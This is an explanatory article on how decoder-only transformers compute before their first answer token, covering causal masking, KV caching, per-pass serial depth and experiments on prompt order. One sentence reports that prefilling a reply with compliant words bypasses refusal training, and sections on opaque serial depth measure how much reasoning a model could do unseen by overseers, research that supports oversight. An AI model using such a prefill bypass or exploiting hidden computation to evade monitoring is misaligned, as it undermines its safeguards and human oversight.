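# Why left-to-right generation limits what a decoder-only transformer can compute before its first answer token

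## What happens between a prompt and the first answer token?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A simple rule then picks one piece, and the network runs again on the lengthened text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call models that write from left to right causal or autoregressive, and describe them as the most common language models today. The GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA families all use one such design, the decoder-only transformer.

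The design of a decoder-only transformer limits how much it can compute before it starts to answer. The network has a fixed number of layers, information moves through them in one direction, and no position in the text can use information from positions to its right. The model therefore has to determine the first word of its answer in a single pass through the layers. It does not follow that the model must have its whole answer ready before it starts to write, though people often say so. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how the network works, and the short prompt "The capital of France is" is enough to show most of it.

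### From text to hidden states

A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. English tokens are often whole words, but other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The example prompt has five tokens, the same number that *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives for the near-identical "The capital of Germany is". The network receives each token as a number. In an example from Hugging Face's *Next token prediction with GPT*, the older model GPT-2 receives "One, two," as 3198, 11, 734, 11, where 11 is the comma.

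The network looks up each number in a table of embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers whose values come from training. The first transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced in 2017, used vectors of 512 numbers. It added to each one a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence, because the model had no other way to make use of word order. (Many later models supply this information inside the attention step instead.)

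From here on, the network holds one vector for each position, and each layer updates all of them. A position's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The 2017 model had six layers in each of its two halves. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) says typical language models have 6 to 200 layers.

### Inside one layer

Each layer consists of an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on every position separately.

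In the attention step the network multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what sort of information is wanted at this position. The key encodes what sort of information a position holds, and the value is the information itself. At the token "is" in the example, a useful query would be one that matches the key of a country name. The network measures the match with a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up), which gives a high score when they point the same way. A function named softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The position then receives the average of the values under those weights. For all positions together the formula is

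$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because they suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.

The term $M$ is the causal mask. Its entry is 0 wherever a position may read another one, and minus infinity wherever the other one comes later. For the example prompt, with the reading position on the left and the position it reads along the top, the mask looks like this:

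| | The | capital | of | France | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **capital** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **of** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **France** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **is** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax exponentiates every score, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a later position gets a weight of exactly zero.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through attention for the three-token text "refund order please". The query at "please" scores 0.5 against the first key, 1.0 against the second and 0.2 against its own. Dividing these scores by the square root of the key length, 2, and applying softmax gives weights of about 0.31, 0.44 and 0.25, so the largest share of what flows into "please" comes from "order". If a fourth token follows, the mask sets its weight in the row for "please" to zero, and the other three weights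 stay the same. Because later text can't affect earlier positions, the hidden states at "The", "capital" and "of" in the example prompt are the same at every layer whether the next word is "France" or "Germany".

One attention operation yields one average per position, which blurs together information from different positions. Models therefore run several operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with vectors of 64 numbers each.

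In the simpler feed-forward step, the network multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the 2017 model, the first matrix expanded the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second reduced it to 512 again. Both steps add their result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the state is a running sum of what the layers have contributed.

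Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, fit the whole computation into a few lines. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as they do, and writing $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of position $i$ after layer $l$:

$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attention}^{(l)}\left(h_1^{(l)},\dots,h_i^{(l)}\right)$$

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{FeedForward}^{(l)}\left(a_i^{(l)}\right)$$

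At each layer, the state of position $i$ depends only on the states of positions 1 to $i$ at the layer below. A result that first appears at layer 20 is available to layer 21 and above, but layer 5 cannot use it within the same pass. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out in one pass.

### From the last hidden state to a token

After the top layer, all five positions have a final hidden state, but the model predicts the next token only from the state at the last prompt token (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026), in this case "is". That state can reflect the word "France" because attention has carried information to it from the earlier position.

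The network takes the dot product of this final vector with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, and adds a learned constant. Softmax turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with a vocabulary of four possible actions by a customer-support agent. Their final hidden vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the vector for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), which gives a logit of 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three actions have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. After softmax, the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

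A real model does the same over its whole vocabulary. A classroom exercise, USC's *What Could the Model Have Said?* (2026), has students type "The capital of France is" and "The most important thing about education is" into TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, and compare the next-token probabilities. One candidate dominates after the first prompt, while several reasonable continuations share the probability after the second. GPT-2 gave " three" a probability of only 39.71% after "One, two,".

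The network outputs this distribution, and a selection rule outside the network then picks a token. Greedy selection takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Dividing the logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax sharpens or flattens the distribution. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the leading action from 0.637 to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. With the same weights, input and numerical conditions, the pass through the layers gives the same distribution every time, so randomness comes only from sampling.

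### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

Suppose the rule picks "Paris". The program appends it, bringing the text to six tokens, then scores the vocabulary again, picks another token and appends that. Raschka points out in *autoregressive text generation* that the program can't select a token until the previous one exists, so a long answer takes many consecutive runs of the model.

The prompt is different, because all of its tokens are there from the start. The network handles the five positions side by side, first at layer 1, then at layer 2, and so on up. Engineers call this phase prefill and the token-by-token phase after it decode. *PrefillShare* (2026) expresses prefill in one line:

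$$(y_1, C_n) = F(X, \varnothing)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt of $n$ tokens and $\varnothing$ is an empty memory. A single pass $F$ reads the prompt and returns both the first output token $y_1$ and a store $C_n$ of what the model computed during that pass. The model therefore has no separate stage of deliberation between reading the prompt and starting its reply.

The KV cache stores the keys and values of every earlier position at every layer. New text cannot change them, so the model can reuse them instead of computing them again. When "Paris" enters the sequence, the network computes a query, key and value for that one position at each layer, compares the query with the cached keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), caching reduces the work per new token from $O(T^2)$, which grows with the square of the text's length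 $T$ in tokens, to $O(T)$, which grows in proportion to it.

*Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) notes that every generated token still has to pass through every layer, even with the cache. Arithmetic tends to be the bottleneck when a model processes long prompts, while reading from memory tends to be the bottleneck when it generates tokens one at a time for a modest number of users.

### Why designers keep the mask

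A decoder-only transformer masks later tokens at every position, even when the whole prompt is available, mainly because of how it is trained. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" gives the network five words to predict, from "capital" after "The" to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A masked network produces a next-token distribution at every position, so one pass over the sentence scores all five predictions, and one pass over a text of several thousand tokens scores several thousand. Without the mask, the network could copy "Paris" from the next position and would learn nothing about capitals. The mask also makes training resemble generation, when later tokens do not exist yet.

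Causal masking also lets the model cache its computations for earlier tokens and reuse them. If earlier positions could read later ones, each new token would change the hidden states across the whole text, and the model would have to recompute them all.

Encoders are transformers without the mask. Every position can attend to every other, so the hidden state at "capital" can include information from "France" from the first layer on. BERT, the best-known encoder, was trained to predict missing words from the text on both sides. This training suits a model that classifies finished text but gives it no natural way to generate new text. The 2017 transformer used an encoder to process a sentence in one language and a masked decoder to generate the translation. Later language models mostly dropped the encoder, a shift that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*,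 attribute to the decoder's suitability for generating text. According to their survey, encoders are provably more powerful than decoders at deciding whether a string belongs to a given formal language, as long as the decoder generates no intermediate tokens first.

### The claim in its loose and exact forms

Every token a model writes becomes input to the next pass and can change what follows. The architecture therefore does not force the model to fix its answer before generation begins, as the loose form of the claim about left-to-right generation says it must. Certain trained models may still tend to settle on an answer early. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an ICML paper, reports results from simple classifiers trained on the hidden state at the last token before a model began to write out its reasoning. The classifiers predicted the model's final answer with a score above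 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The first token usually doesn't contain the whole answer. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. It first gives a high probability to "Charles", and another pass produces "Darwin" only after "Charles" has been added to the text. The first token still matters a lot because every later token builds on it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites work by Yeom and colleagues which finds that a model commits to an answer at the first generated token. It also cites a safety-related result by Qi and colleagues that starting the model's reply with the first few words of a compliant answer is enough to get past its training to refuse.

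The first answer token is the first token that commits the model to an answer, such as "Paris" in either "Paris" or "The answer is Paris". Given the preceding text, the model must determine the probability distribution over this token by the end of one forward pass, which is one run through all the layers. If the model answers immediately, it reads the prompt in that same pass.

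## How many computing steps in a row fit into one pass?

A pass allows one attention step per layer. At layer $\ell$, each position attends to itself and earlier positions, using their states after layer $\ell-1$. The embeddings have gone through no attention, so the states after layer 1 have at most one attention step behind them. Each later layer adds one more, so the states after the last layer, $L$, have at most $L$ steps behind them. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. A 60-layer model can string together at most 60 attention steps, whether the prompt is a ten-word question or a novel.

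### The grid of states

When a three-layer model processes the five-token prompt "The capital of France is", its hidden states form a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. The grid has 20 states in four rows of five, including the embeddings as the bottom row. The first output token comes from the top right corner, which is the state at "is" after layer 3. The table shows how many attention steps remain between each state and that corner.

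| | The | capital | of | France | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After layer 3** | no route | no route | no route | no route | 0 |
| **After layer 2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **After layer 1** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Embeddings** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Sixteen of the 20 states can influence the first output token. The other four are the top states at "The", "capital", "of" and "France". Reading them would take a fourth layer, which the model doesn't have, so they are useful only in training.

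Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the set of earlier states that position $t$ can draw on at layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(t,\ell)=\{(t',\ell') : t'<t,\ \ell'<\ell\}$$

where $t'$ is an earlier position and $\ell'$ a lower layer. For "is" at layer 3, this gives four positions at three levels each, or 12 states. The three lower states of "is" itself and the corner state make up the rest of the 16. For "France" at layer 2, the set has only six members, the embeddings and layer-1 states of the three words before it. The layer-2 state at "capital" is not among them, although the network computes it at the same moment.

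Each step through the grid goes up exactly one row and can also move any distance to the right. Information can therefore get from "The" to "is" in a single attention step. A relay that stops for some processing at every word on the way needs four moves to the right, so it needs four layers, and this model has only three. A longer prompt wouldn't help, because extra tokens add columns to the grid but no rows. They give the model more width, meaning more states it can work on side by side.

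### The way back down

The grid also has no routes from higher layers to lower ones, so a result that forms late can't use knowledge stored only in earlier layers. To complete the prompt "The capital of the country where Pelé was born is", the model has to get from Pelé to Brazil and then from Brazil to Brasília. Suppose a 60-layer model reaches Brazil in layer 45 but stores its knowledge of capitals in layers 20 to 35 (the numbers are made up). The layers that could look up Brazil's capital have already run, so the second lookup can't happen in this pass unless some layer above 45 holds the same knowledge.

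A second pass does not solve the problem on its own. The KV cache stores intermediate results from each position, but a later position can read a result from layer 45 only at layer 46 or above. Wang and colleagues call such results "depth-frozen". The top layer's output never enters the cache. Only the emitted token returns to the first layer. If the model first writes "Brazil", that word enters the next pass as an embedding, and all 60 layers can use it.

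Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, set out the two channels side by side:

$$\text{attention:}\quad h_i^{(\ell)} \to h_j^{(\ell+1)} \quad (i\le j)$$

$$\text{token:}\quad h_i^{(L)} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{(0)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the next-token distribution at position $i$, and $x_{i+1}$ is the token that the selection rule picks from it. The first channel carries information only upward through the layers, and the second is the only one that carries it from the top layer back to the bottom. When an intermediate result forms too high in the stack for the layers that need it, the model must recompute it in a lower layer or fail. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) already noted that a standard transformer can build a state only from lower-layer representations of the past,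 and proposed a design without that restriction.

The token channel is also very narrow. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most $\log_2 128{,}000$, or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much. A thousand tokens of written reasoning could therefore carry about 17,000 bits, roughly a quarter of what fits into one hidden state.

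Both figures are upper limits. A token conveys the full 17 bits only when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, which is never close to true of ordinary text, and a trained model need not fill its hidden states with useful information. The comparison also applies only to information that returns to lower layers through a generated token. Going up the layers, later positions read keys and values computed from whole hidden states, so a result from layer 45 stays available in some detail to the layers above it.

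This restriction lets designers train the network on all the positions of a text at once. Wang and colleagues point out that this benefit disappears during generation, because the model produces tokens one at a time anyway. Their design, like several others, takes advantage of this by sending hidden states back down to lower layers.

### What counts as a step?

"One attention step per layer" is a rough unit, because a layer contains matrix multiplications, a softmax and several normalisations, and it is not obvious which of these should count as separate steps. Engineers can also draw layer boundaries in different places, particularly in unusual designs.

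In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use a finer unit from complexity theory. Because they are interested in oversight, they want to know how much reasoning a model could do without writing any of it down. They treat the network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations with no loops. Each operation, or gate, either combines two numbers (by adding them, for example, or taking the larger) or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates along its longest path from input to output.

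Many different circuits compute the same function, so the depth of a network $f$ is the depth of the shallowest one:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\,\text{in}\,C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

$C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The number of gates in a circuit must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without that limit, an enormous lookup table covering every possible input could replace any computation, however long, at a depth no greater than the size of the input.

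Opaque serial depth applies this measure to the stretches of computation that people can't read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in the circuit as interpretable and measure the depth between them. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens. Every token ends one path and starts another, so the opaque serial depth of a decoder-only transformer equals the depth of a single forward pass at the longest input it accepts. The depth limit holds whether or not people can actually follow the text, because the computation returns to the first layer only through a token.

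With this unit, the length of the prompt does matter, but only slightly. A gate takes at most two numbers, so adding up a long list takes several rounds. Eight numbers become four sums, then two, then one, which takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ rounds. A list of 131,072 numbers needs 17. Attention averages over all $T$ positions it can read, so it takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds per layer. Multiplying by a matrix also means adding up long lists, each as long as the hidden state. For $L$ layers and hidden states of $d$ numbers, the total is $O(L(\log T+\log d))$ rounds.

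A small example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and sets negative results to zero (one step). Each unit in the second layer multiplies (one step), adds four products (two steps) and sets negative results to zero (one step). The output multiplies (one step) and adds (two steps). The longest path has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

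Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest has 1 billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of those layers, each position can attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and each layer takes 169 steps. The other four attend to the whole context and take $151 + 2\log_2 T$ steps each, or 181 at the maximum of 32,768 tokens. The logarithm appears twice because the softmax sums over every position and the averaging then does so again. Embedding, final normalisation and output add 48 steps, for a total of 4,490. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, takes 11,662 steps at its full context of 128,000 tokens, which is only 2.6 times as many steps as the smallest for 27 times as many parameters.

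### A formula for standard models

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a shortcut for standard transformers. Their paper grew out of a September 2026 blog post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. With $T$ again for the number of tokens and $d$ for the hidden size,

$$\text{depth}\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 T\rceil+17\right)$$

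where the brackets round up to a whole number. The formula assumes attention heads of size 128, a feed-forward step that widens the vector fourfold, and attention over the whole context in every layer.

The terms correspond to six long sums that each layer has to carry out one after another. Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens:

| Operation in one layer | Numbers to add up | Steps |
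|---|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | 8,192 | 13 |
| Match a query with a key | 128 | 7 |
| Average the values over the context | 131,072 | 17 |
| Combine the attention heads | 8,192 | 13 |
| First feed-forward matrix | 8,192 | 13 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 32,768 | 15 |
| Everything else | | 8 |
| **Total** | | **86** |

Sixty layers of 86 steps each make 5,160 steps. Doubling the context to 262,144 tokens adds one step per layer, which raises the total by 60, or about 1 percent. Doubling the hidden size adds four steps per layer, or 240 in total. Doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that, for a model with a hidden size of 4,000, even going from one token to a billion less than doubles the number of steps in a row.

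This 60-layer example is close in shape to Gemma 3 27B, yet its depth is less than half of 11,662. The two groups count differently. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several small operations in a row can merge into one. They also pack two 16-bit numbers into one value where possible, and let normalisations run in parallel with other work. Their careful count for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 steps, compared with 4,490 in the DeepMind count. The table below gives both sets of figures and those from an automatic calculator released by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The figures in the last column come from applying the Redwood formula to each model's published dimensions.

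| Model | Layers | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand | Automatic calculator | Redwood formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 | 1,976 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 | 2,788 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 | 3,936 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 | 5,332 |

The calculator runs in seconds and needs only the architecture, but its estimates are about 28 percent above the hand counts because it misses shortcuts, such as folding the addition of a constant into a longer sum. No single number in the table is a model's definitive depth. The ratios between models are much steadier, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

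All of these figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest circuit for a given network is intractable, so both groups construct one circuit that works and count its steps, and a shallower one may well exist. The bounds describe the architecture's capacity, not how much of it a trained model uses. Most of the 86 steps in a layer go into adding up long lists of numbers, so 5,160 steps are not equivalent to 5,160 steps of reasoning. If each step of a problem takes an attention lookup that depends on the one before, the limit is still the 60 layers, and a model may use far fewer. A computation that needs a longer chain of steps than the bound allows cannot fit into one pass, however well the model has learned.

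Depth can greatly overstate useful computation, as it does in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model. Each of its 61 layers runs two repetitive normalisation routines of about 100 steps each, which add about 12,200 steps in total. But each routine works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can do almost no reasoning. Redwood Research treats the high figure as a flaw in the measure.

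### How fast depth is growing

Sheffield and colleagues find that depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, even as open models have become much larger and better. Besides DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main exception is the open model Kimi-K3, which replaces some of its attention with a component that carries a running state from token to token. The researchers take its extra depth more seriously than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, though they consider the increase moderate. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

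Developers have added capacity mostly in other ways, such as widening the hidden states or using a mixture-of-experts design, which splits the feed-forward step into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their calculator on a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for any one token. They got 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones that use similar compute. The comparison is loose because their example has 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and they used a context of only 512 tokens, but it shows how little depth a very large model can have.

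Redwood Research estimates how fast depth is growing. Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. Under a well-known rule for using training compute efficiently, the number of active parameters grows as the square root of training compute, so depth would grow as the eighth root of compute. Training compute at the frontier has been growing about fivefold a year. If all three patterns hold, depth will increase by a factor of $5^{1/8}\approx1.22$ a year and double every three to four years.

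A comparison within one model family suggests somewhat faster growth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports an automatically calculated bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B at 256,000 tokens, about 43 percent above the automatic figure for Gemma 3 27B. The longer context explains very little of the increase. However, automatic counts depend on how programmers wrote the model's code, and neither figure is comparable with Redwood's 17,000.

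There is little evidence about the depth of closed models beyond a remark by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, which Raschka quotes in full. Pachocki put the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He was responding to press reports that Astra sends text through some of its layers more than once, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Raschka notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's description equally well. Under that description, Astra could also be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, as Sheffield and colleagues think plausible.

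## Why can a model not revise its reading of earlier text?

A model cannot revise its reading of earlier text because later text cannot change the hidden states at earlier positions. If a later word shows that an earlier one meant something else, the model can record the correction only at the later word's position or after it.

Linguists study this kind of correction with garden-path sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Most readers first think the man is hunting the deer, and have to drop that reading at "ran". In "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", that reading is correct. A decoder-only transformer computes the same states at "the deer" in both sentences, at every layer, because the sentences don't differ until the next word. In the first sentence, the states at "ran" and beyond can encode the right reading, but the old states stay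 in the KV cache, and later tokens can attend to the old states as well as the new ones.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested which reading of a garden-path sentence later text draws on, using open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Ding gave each model a garden-path sentence followed by a fragment such as "While the nurse washed the baby", and measured how strongly the model treated "the baby" as the object of "washed". With punctuation and verb choice controlled for, the garden-path sentence roughly doubled the odds of the object reading, which is about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the noun really is an object.

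Ding then replaced the states at "the deer" with states of the same words from a version with a comma after "hunted". The comma rules out the wrong reading from the start. Across nine models, 37 percent of the effect remained on average, and in the two largest almost none did. When Ding instead replaced the states at "ran into the woods", the effect stayed intact. So the wrong reading mostly reaches later text through the uncorrected states at "the deer".

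Explicit corrections have a similar problem. Ding gave models the text "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and looked at how they continued "To confirm, the meeting is on". In a control version, the Thursday event was a dinner. Compared with the control, the corrected statement multiplied the odds of Thursday against Monday by between 1.8 and 10 in eight of nine models. These higher odds don't mean that the models answered Thursday. In six of the nine, the effect came through the positions after the first statement, including the correction itself, so frozen states explain only part of the effect.

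### Where the comparison takes place

Many tasks require a model to compare two parts of a prompt, and the causal mask allows this only at positions from the later part onward. If the prompt lists several objects and then asks which one is a fruit, the model has to encode every object without information about the question, and it can make the comparison only once it reaches the question. If the question comes first, the model can check each object as it reads it.

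Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found that Llama-70B does both. When the list comes before the question, a small group of attention heads in the middle layers compares the items with the criterion at the last tokens of the prompt. The heads' queries encode the criterion ("is this a fruit?"), and the heads attend to the matching item. Copying these queries from a prompt about finding a fruit into one about finding a vehicle made the model pick the fruit from the second prompt's list in 86 percent of cases. On questions the model normally got right, disabling 79 of these heads cut accuracy to 22.5 percent, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6 percent.

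When the question came first, copying the queries had almost no effect because the model had already marked the matching object in that object's hidden states. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the mark on a different object, the model chose that object regardless of the question. A model can therefore work around the mask by doing the comparison at a different position. It is less clear how well this works when the comparison is harder than identifying a fruit.

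### Passage first or passage last

Multiple-choice reading tests can measure this. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 decoder-only models the same items in two orders. One prompt gave the passage, then the question and four options, while the other gave the question and options, then the passage. Both ended with "Among A to D, the answer is:", and the model's answer was whichever of the four letters had the highest probability as the next token, so the model had to compute its answer in one pass. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families and had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

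| Accuracy (%) | Passage first | Passage last | Gap | Passage last, options repeated after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 39.1 | 32.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
| SciQ (school science) | 94.2 | 86.9 | 7.3 | 91.8 |
| RACE-M (middle-school reading) | 74.3 | 49.6 | 24.8 | 63.5 |
| RACE-H (high-school reading) | 69.5 | 48.8 | 20.7 | 59.7 |
| **Average** | **69.3** | **54.5** | **14.7** | **62.8** |

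All 21 models did worse on average when the passage came last. The drop was largest on the two RACE tests, which have the longest passages.

Ok and Lee considered three explanations. One was that the passage-last format is rare in training. If so, instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, should widen the gap, because it uses many passage-first prompts. But in nine pairs of models with and without such tuning, the gap was about the same (14.1 and 14.7 points). Showing the models five worked examples of the passage-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but these results don't rule it out. A model could learn a preference for one order before instruction tuning, and the smallest Qwen 3 model gained 11 points from the examples.

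Ok and Lee also tested whether models lose track of the options while reading a long passage. When asked to repeat the options, the models produced an exact copy 94.7 percent of the time when the passage came last and 93.5 percent when it came first, so the options were still retrievable.

That left the mask. When the passage comes last, the hidden states at the options, $h_O$, are a function of the question $Q$ and the options $O$ alone. They carry no information about the passage $C$ beyond what the question and options already give, which in the notation of information theory is

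$$h_O=f(Q,O)\quad\Rightarrow\quad I(h_O;C\mid Q,O)=0$$

When the passage comes first, the states at each option can already reflect how well the option fits it.

### Models without the mask

If the mask causes the gap, models that can read in both directions should not have one. Ok and Lee ran the same test on several other model designs. The figures below are averages for each type of model, and guessing would score 25 percent.

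| Design | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only transformers (21 models) | 69.3 | 54.5 | 14.7 |
| Encoder-decoders (Flan-T5, 4 sizes) | 68.0 | 65.7 | 2.3 |
| Encoders only (BERT and relatives, 6 models) | 21.7 | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion model (Dream 7B, 2 versions) | 78.6 | 78.0 | 0.5 |
| State-space model (FalconMamba 7B, 2 versions) | 73.1 | 54.6 | 18.5 |
| Small state-space models (5 models) | 24.4 | 23.4 | 0.9 |

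The encoder-only models are not a useful comparison here because they scored slightly below chance in both orders, and a model that cannot do the task has no accuracy to lose when the order changes. Ok and Lee set aside the small state-space models for this reason, yet still count the encoders as evidence for their explanation.

Flan-T5 and Dream are much better evidence. Flan-T5 processes the whole prompt with an unmasked encoder before a decoder writes the answer. Dream is a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens over several rounds and can use text on both sides of a gap. Both did well on the test, and order hardly affected their results. Their developers also trained them differently from the decoder-only models, so the mask isn't the only difference.

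FalconMamba has no attention, but it also reads from left to right, carrying a running summary of what it has read. Its gap was even larger than that of the decoder-only transformers, so the problem comes from reading in one direction and is not specific to attention.

### Changing the model from inside

Comparing designs always leaves other differences in play. Ok and Lee therefore also intervened in the decoder-only models themselves.

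With the passage first, they blocked attention from the options to the passage, changing nothing else. Average accuracy fell by 26.8 points, from 69.3 to 42.5 percent, far more than the 14.7 points that models lose when the passage moves to the end. The loss varied by model family, at about 13 points for Llama, 11 for Gemma and 40 for Qwen. The Llama and Gemma losses are close to what those models lose from the change of order (about 13 and 14 points), as the mask explanation predicts. Several Qwen models fell to chance even on SciQ, where the 3-billion-parameter version dropped from 98 to 25 percent, although it scores 93 percent with the passage last. In these models, the block evidently broke something more general than the comparison between options and passage.

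The reverse intervention copied the states at the options from the passage-first run into the passage-last run, in the middle and later layers. This raised passage-last accuracy by 6.0 points on average. The effect again differed by model family, with Qwen models gaining about 9 points, Gemma models gaining about 7, and Llama models losing 1. A failed transplant is only weak evidence against the mask explanation, because the transplanted states come from a prompt where the options were in different positions. But for Llama, this intervention does not support that explanation either.

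Repeating the options after the passage lets the second copy attend to the passage, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Accuracy rose in all 21 models, by 8.2 points on average, which closes a little over half of the gap.

Chain of thought should help too, because each reasoning token comes after both the options and the passage. When the models reasoned step by step, the gap between the two orders shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points, but accuracy fell in both. It dropped from 69.3 to 58.1 percent with the passage first and from 54.5 to 50.6 with it last. Ok and Lee scored these written answers differently from the single-letter ones, so accuracy with and without reasoning isn't comparable, and the smaller gap may have little to do with the mask. Their test of Gemini 3 Flash allows a fairer comparison, because they read the answer from the model's generated text both with and without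 reasoning. Without reasoning, it scored 87.4 percent with the passage first and 75.5 with it last. With chain of thought, it scored 92.9 and 90.9, so the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0 while accuracy rose in both orders.

### Is the mask the whole explanation?

When the passage comes last, the options cannot attend to it, so Ok and Lee describe it as "invisible to options". The final position can still attend to both the passage and the options, and models make some use of a passage placed there. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.4 percent with no passage, 9 points less than with the passage at the end. In a further test, ten smaller models answered questions in their own words. Their answers scored 61.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones when the passage came before the question, 49.5 when it came after, and 17.3 without it.

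When the options come before the passage, every passage token can attend to them, so the model could mark the sentences that support option B while processing them, much as Llama-70B marks a fruit when the question comes first. The final position can also use all of the model's layers. The mask is therefore less restrictive than Ok and Lee suggest when they argue that the final position has to match the evidence with the options in a single step. They acknowledge that a good enough final step could make up for options encoded without the passage. Their results thus measure how well current models perform under the mask, not a limit that it imposes on every possible model.

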